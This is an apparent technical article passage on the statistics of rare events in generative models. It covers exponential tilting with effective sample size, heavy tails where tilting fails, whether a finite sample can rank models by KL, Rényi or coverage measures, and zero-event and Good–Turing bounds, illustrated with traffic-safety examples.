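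A tester with real data usually knows neither Z nor the KL divergence. The variance estimated from the sample can be misleading, so Chatterjee and Diaconis propose dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights and averaging this share over repeated samples, with 1% as a possible limit. By that standard, 10,000 normal points support a tilt of up to about β = 1.4. At β = 3, the largest point typically has about 12% of the weight, so Mandal and colleagues' new training set would contain roughly 1,200 copies of it.

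Like the effective sample size, this check can't reveal a region that the sample never reached.

### Tests with mild and strong tilts

Bounded scores are much easier to tilt. For a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, the effective fraction is about 2/β when β is large, so a tilt of β = 20 leaves an effective 10% of the points. For a normally distributed score, a tilt of the same strength relative to the standard deviation would leave about three in a quadrillion.

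Mandal and colleagues used bounded data in their main experiments. They drew independent values between 0 and 1, mixed them into correlated averages, and tilted all the coordinates equally. In ten dimensions at β = 2, the error fell steadily as n rose from 100 to 100,000, at about the theoretical rate. But the effective fraction was roughly a quarter, estimated from their recipe, so the tilt was mild.

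Another experiment used 5 million points in 50 dimensions. At β = 1, 2 and 2.5, the diffusion model's samples looked about as close to the target as the reweighted data did, and closer than samples from two guidance methods. The same calculation gives about 900,000, 7,000 and 200 effective points for these three values of β. With only 10,000 data points, β = 2.5 would in theory have left less than one effective point.

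The paper also applies the method to daily temperature maps of India for May and June from 1950 to 2024, raising the average temperature by one degree. If the daily national average is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the effective sample size after tilting is about 64% of the number of days, though neighbouring days are not independent. The paper shows maps from the tilted model but doesn't measure their accuracy. The experiment shows that the method can produce a somewhat warmer climate, which is much easier than producing a once-in-a-century heatwave.

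### When there is no tilted distribution

If the data follow a power law and the score is the outcome itself, exp(βx) eventually grows faster than any power of x, so Z(β) is infinite for every positive β and the tilted distribution does not exist. But the average of exp(βx) over a dataset is always finite, so a program will still return a reweighted sample that looks valid.

In 10,000 draws from a power law that starts at 1 and has tail index 1.7, the largest value is typically around 225 and the second largest around 150. At β = 0.1, the largest then has about 1,800 times the weight of the second and over 99.9% of the total weight, so a new training set drawn with these weights would consist almost entirely of copies of it.

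A weaker tilt is harder to recognise as invalid. At β = 0.01, the largest point in a typical sample has only about 0.1% of the weight, and the effective sample size is over 95% of the actual size, so the sample passes both checks. But in a dataset of a million points, the largest is around 3,400 and has nearly all the weight. Collecting more data makes the result less stable, because there is no tilted distribution for it to approach.

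Mandal and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case because they require either bounded data or finite values of Z. Financial losses, which fall within one of the paper's intended applications, often have tails close to a power law.

One solution is to cap the score. *Exact bounds on the truncated-tilted mean, with applications* (2011) studies tilts of the form exp(β·min(x, w)). With the score capped at w, Z is finite for any distribution, but outcomes above w keep their original odds relative to one another. The cap works best when it is set low enough that a reasonable number of data points exceed it, so that no single point dominates.

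Another solution is to use log x as the score. The weight of x is then x^β, and Z is finite as long as β is less than the tail index α. The tilted data still follow a power law, with a heavier tail of index α − β.

### Which measures a finite sample can settle

A shortage of extremes also makes a generator harder to judge. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, consider a judge who has to choose the better of two models, given the probabilities that each model assigns and m independent draws from the data distribution.

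A measure of error f is strongly evaluable if, for any tolerance ε and risk δ, some finite m lets the judge choose a model that satisfies

f(chosen model) ≤ f(other model) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. It is weakly evaluable if the same is possible with c·f(other model) on the right, for some fixed factor c. The sample size m can depend on ε, δ and c, but it must work for every pair of models and every data distribution.

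| Measure of error | Can a finite sample rank two models by it? |
|---|---|
| Difference in one bounded quantity, such as the share of scenes with a collision | Yes |
| Largest difference over a limited class of yes-or-no tests | Yes |
| Total variation, the largest difference over all events | Only up to a factor of 3 |
| Difference in the average of an unbounded quantity, such as fire size with no upper limit | No |
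| KL and Rényi divergences | No |
| Coverage profile | Only under extra conditions |

A class of tests is "limited" here if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of outcomes that the tests can divide into two groups in every possible way.

The positive results are less useful for rare events than they seem. Estimating the share of scenes with a collision to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 18,000 draws. But if real collisions happen once in 1,000 scenes, a generator that never produces one is still within that tolerance. Tail coverage error avoids this problem by comparing ratios, but estimating those ratios requires enough real exceedances.

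The proof for the KL and Rényi divergences uses two models that swap the probabilities of two rare outcomes. Suppose that model A assigns a probability of one in a million to a tyre blowout and one in a trillion to a child running into the road. Model B swaps these probabilities and is otherwise identical. One model is exactly right, and the other makes a real danger a million times too rare. There is a 90% chance that 100,000 recorded scenes contain neither event, in which case the judge can only guess which model is right.

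In this example the KL divergence between the models is only 0.000014, so either choice would satisfy a tolerance of 0.01. To push the divergence above 1, the proof has to give the less likely event a probability of around e^(−2,000,000). A low KL divergence is therefore poor evidence of tail coverage, because an event that no sample contains can make it enormous, while a less extreme, millionfold error in probability barely raises it.

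For the Rényi divergence of order 2, a less extreme example is enough, such as a wrong model that gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. This divergence is the negative logarithm of the effective fraction, so without further assumptions, a finite sample cannot be used to certify that the effective fraction is large enough.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, introduced a measure that limits the influence of any single outcome. The coverage profile at N is the share of real data to which the model gives 1/N or less of its true probability:

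Cov_N = probability, under the data distribution, that (data density)/p ≥ N.

Lower coverage values are better. Chen and colleagues developed the measure for language models that make N attempts at a problem and keep the best one. If a correct answer is common in the data and the model gives it more than 1/N of its true probability, the model should find it within a modest multiple of N attempts. In an experiment on graph reasoning, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than the KL divergence did.

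The coverage profile also describes when importance weights can correct a generator. When a tester reweights n generated samples to match the data distribution, Beh and colleagues' condition, in terms of the profile, is that Cov_N tends to zero as n grows, where N is any fixed fraction of n. Otherwise, some part of the real data has weights too large for the sample to represent.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for N > e,

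Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e).

A KL divergence of 0.1 guarantees that no more than 1.7% of real data are at least 1,000 times too rare in the model. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require a KL divergence below 0.000006.

Chen and colleagues also consider a model that learns a single rare event from n examples. If none of the examples contains the event, the model gives it probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only P, the event's true probability, because that is the share of data the model misses. Omitting a rare event therefore barely changes the profile, however serious the omission, just as it barely changes the coverage scores for failures.

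Chen and colleagues point out that the profile generally can't be estimated, because it depends on the unknown data density. Aiyer and colleagues prove that it isn't even weakly evaluable. Their construction needs only two outcomes, neither of them very rare. With N = 10, it could look like this:

| Distribution | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Model B | 99.5% | 0.5% |
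| Data distribution, first possibility | 95% | 5% |
| Data distribution, second possibility | 94.999% | 5.001% |

Under the first possibility, outcome 1 is exactly ten times too rare in model A and outcome 2 is exactly ten times too rare in model B, so Cov₁₀ is 95% for A and 5% for B. Under the second, the ratio for outcome 1 in model A is just below 10, so A's Cov₁₀ drops to zero while B's stays at about 5%. This changes which model is better, but telling the two possibilities apart would take hundreds of millions of draws, and more if the difference were even smaller.

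This failure comes from the sharp threshold at N, so we can infer little from it about rare events. Aiyer and colleagues show that the profile becomes strongly evaluable if no ratio is close to N and every real outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is one in a million, N = 10, and every ratio is either below 5 or above 15, their formula requires about 490 million samples for 95% confidence. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so traffic scenes have no minimum probability unless the tester first sorts them into categories.

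### Zero events and unseen kinds

A simpler calculation gives a limit without a model. If an event has probability P, the chance that it never occurs in n independent samples is (1 − P)^n. Setting this to 5% gives P ≈ −log(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After n samples with no events, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the event's probability is below about 3/n.

A dataset of 10,000 scenes without a collision only shows that collisions occur in fewer than about one in 3,300 scenes. A million miles of driving without a crash only shows that a car's crash rate is below about three per million miles, and that upper limit is no better than the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

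By the same formula, a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once requires about 3 million samples. Seeing it once in n samples gives only a rough estimate of its frequency, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n.

The 3/n rule applies to an event that the tester has thought of. For kinds of event that nobody has listed, the Good–Turing estimate gives their total probability:

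probability that the next sample is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/n.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet in the dataset the "missing mass". If engineers sort 1,000 recorded crashes into kinds and 12 kinds appear only once, they should expect about 12 in 1,000 future crashes, or 1.2%, to be of a new kind. The related Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new kinds a further sample will contain.

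*Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) notes that the Good–Turing estimate works without assumptions about how probability is spread over the kinds. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), the estimate closely followed the true missing mass for two synthetic distributions. General bounds on its error are of order 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 crashes, so an estimate of 1.2% doesn't rule out a true missing mass of a few percent.

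The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort the crashes. If they treat every crash as unique, each kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. If they use only "front", "side" and "rear", the estimate is probably zero.

The formula's estimate means different things for real and generated samples. *NOVA* (2026) applies the formula to a generator's own output to estimate the chance that the next output will be of a new kind. A generator that repeats three kinds of crash will soon get an estimate of zero, even if real crashes come in 60 kinds. A tester who wants to estimate how much of reality is missing from the records has to apply the formula to the records. Any coverage score that uses those records as its reference omits the same missing share.

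### Evidence from outside the dataset

Physics can show what would happen in situations nobody has recorded. A car travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 45 metres to stop, so it will hit a child who appears 30 metres ahead unless it steers away. This calculation assumes that the grip and braking values still hold in the new situation, and it doesn't show how often children run into the road. A known physical limit can also keep Z finite by bounding the score.

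Crash databases cover far more driving than detailed recordings do. If the 45,000 km of highD motorway recordings used earlier contain no crashes, the 3/n rule gives only an upper limit of one crash per 15,000 km, which is about 36 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. If police records covering 100 billion miles include 200 crashes of a certain kind, the rate is two per billion miles, with a random error of about 7%. This assumes that the police record nearly all such crashes, that the mileage is accurate, and that traffic hasn't changed. Most police records also contain too little detail to reconstruct how each crash developed.

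A tail model extends the data by assuming that the extremes follow a particular curve. Suppose that 1% of observations exceed 10 and 0.1% exceed 20. An exponential tail that falls tenfold for every 10 units fits both figures exactly, and so does a power law that falls tenfold each time the value doubles. The level that one observation in a million exceeds is 50 under the exponential and 160 under the power law. A value above 50 is about 48 times as likely under the power law.

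A dataset of 10,000 values is too small to reliably distinguish the power law from the exponential, since it would contain about one value above 40 under the power law and probably none under the exponential. The choice of tail also determines whether tilting is possible. If the score is the observation itself, the exponential tail allows any β below 0.23, while the power law allows no positive β.
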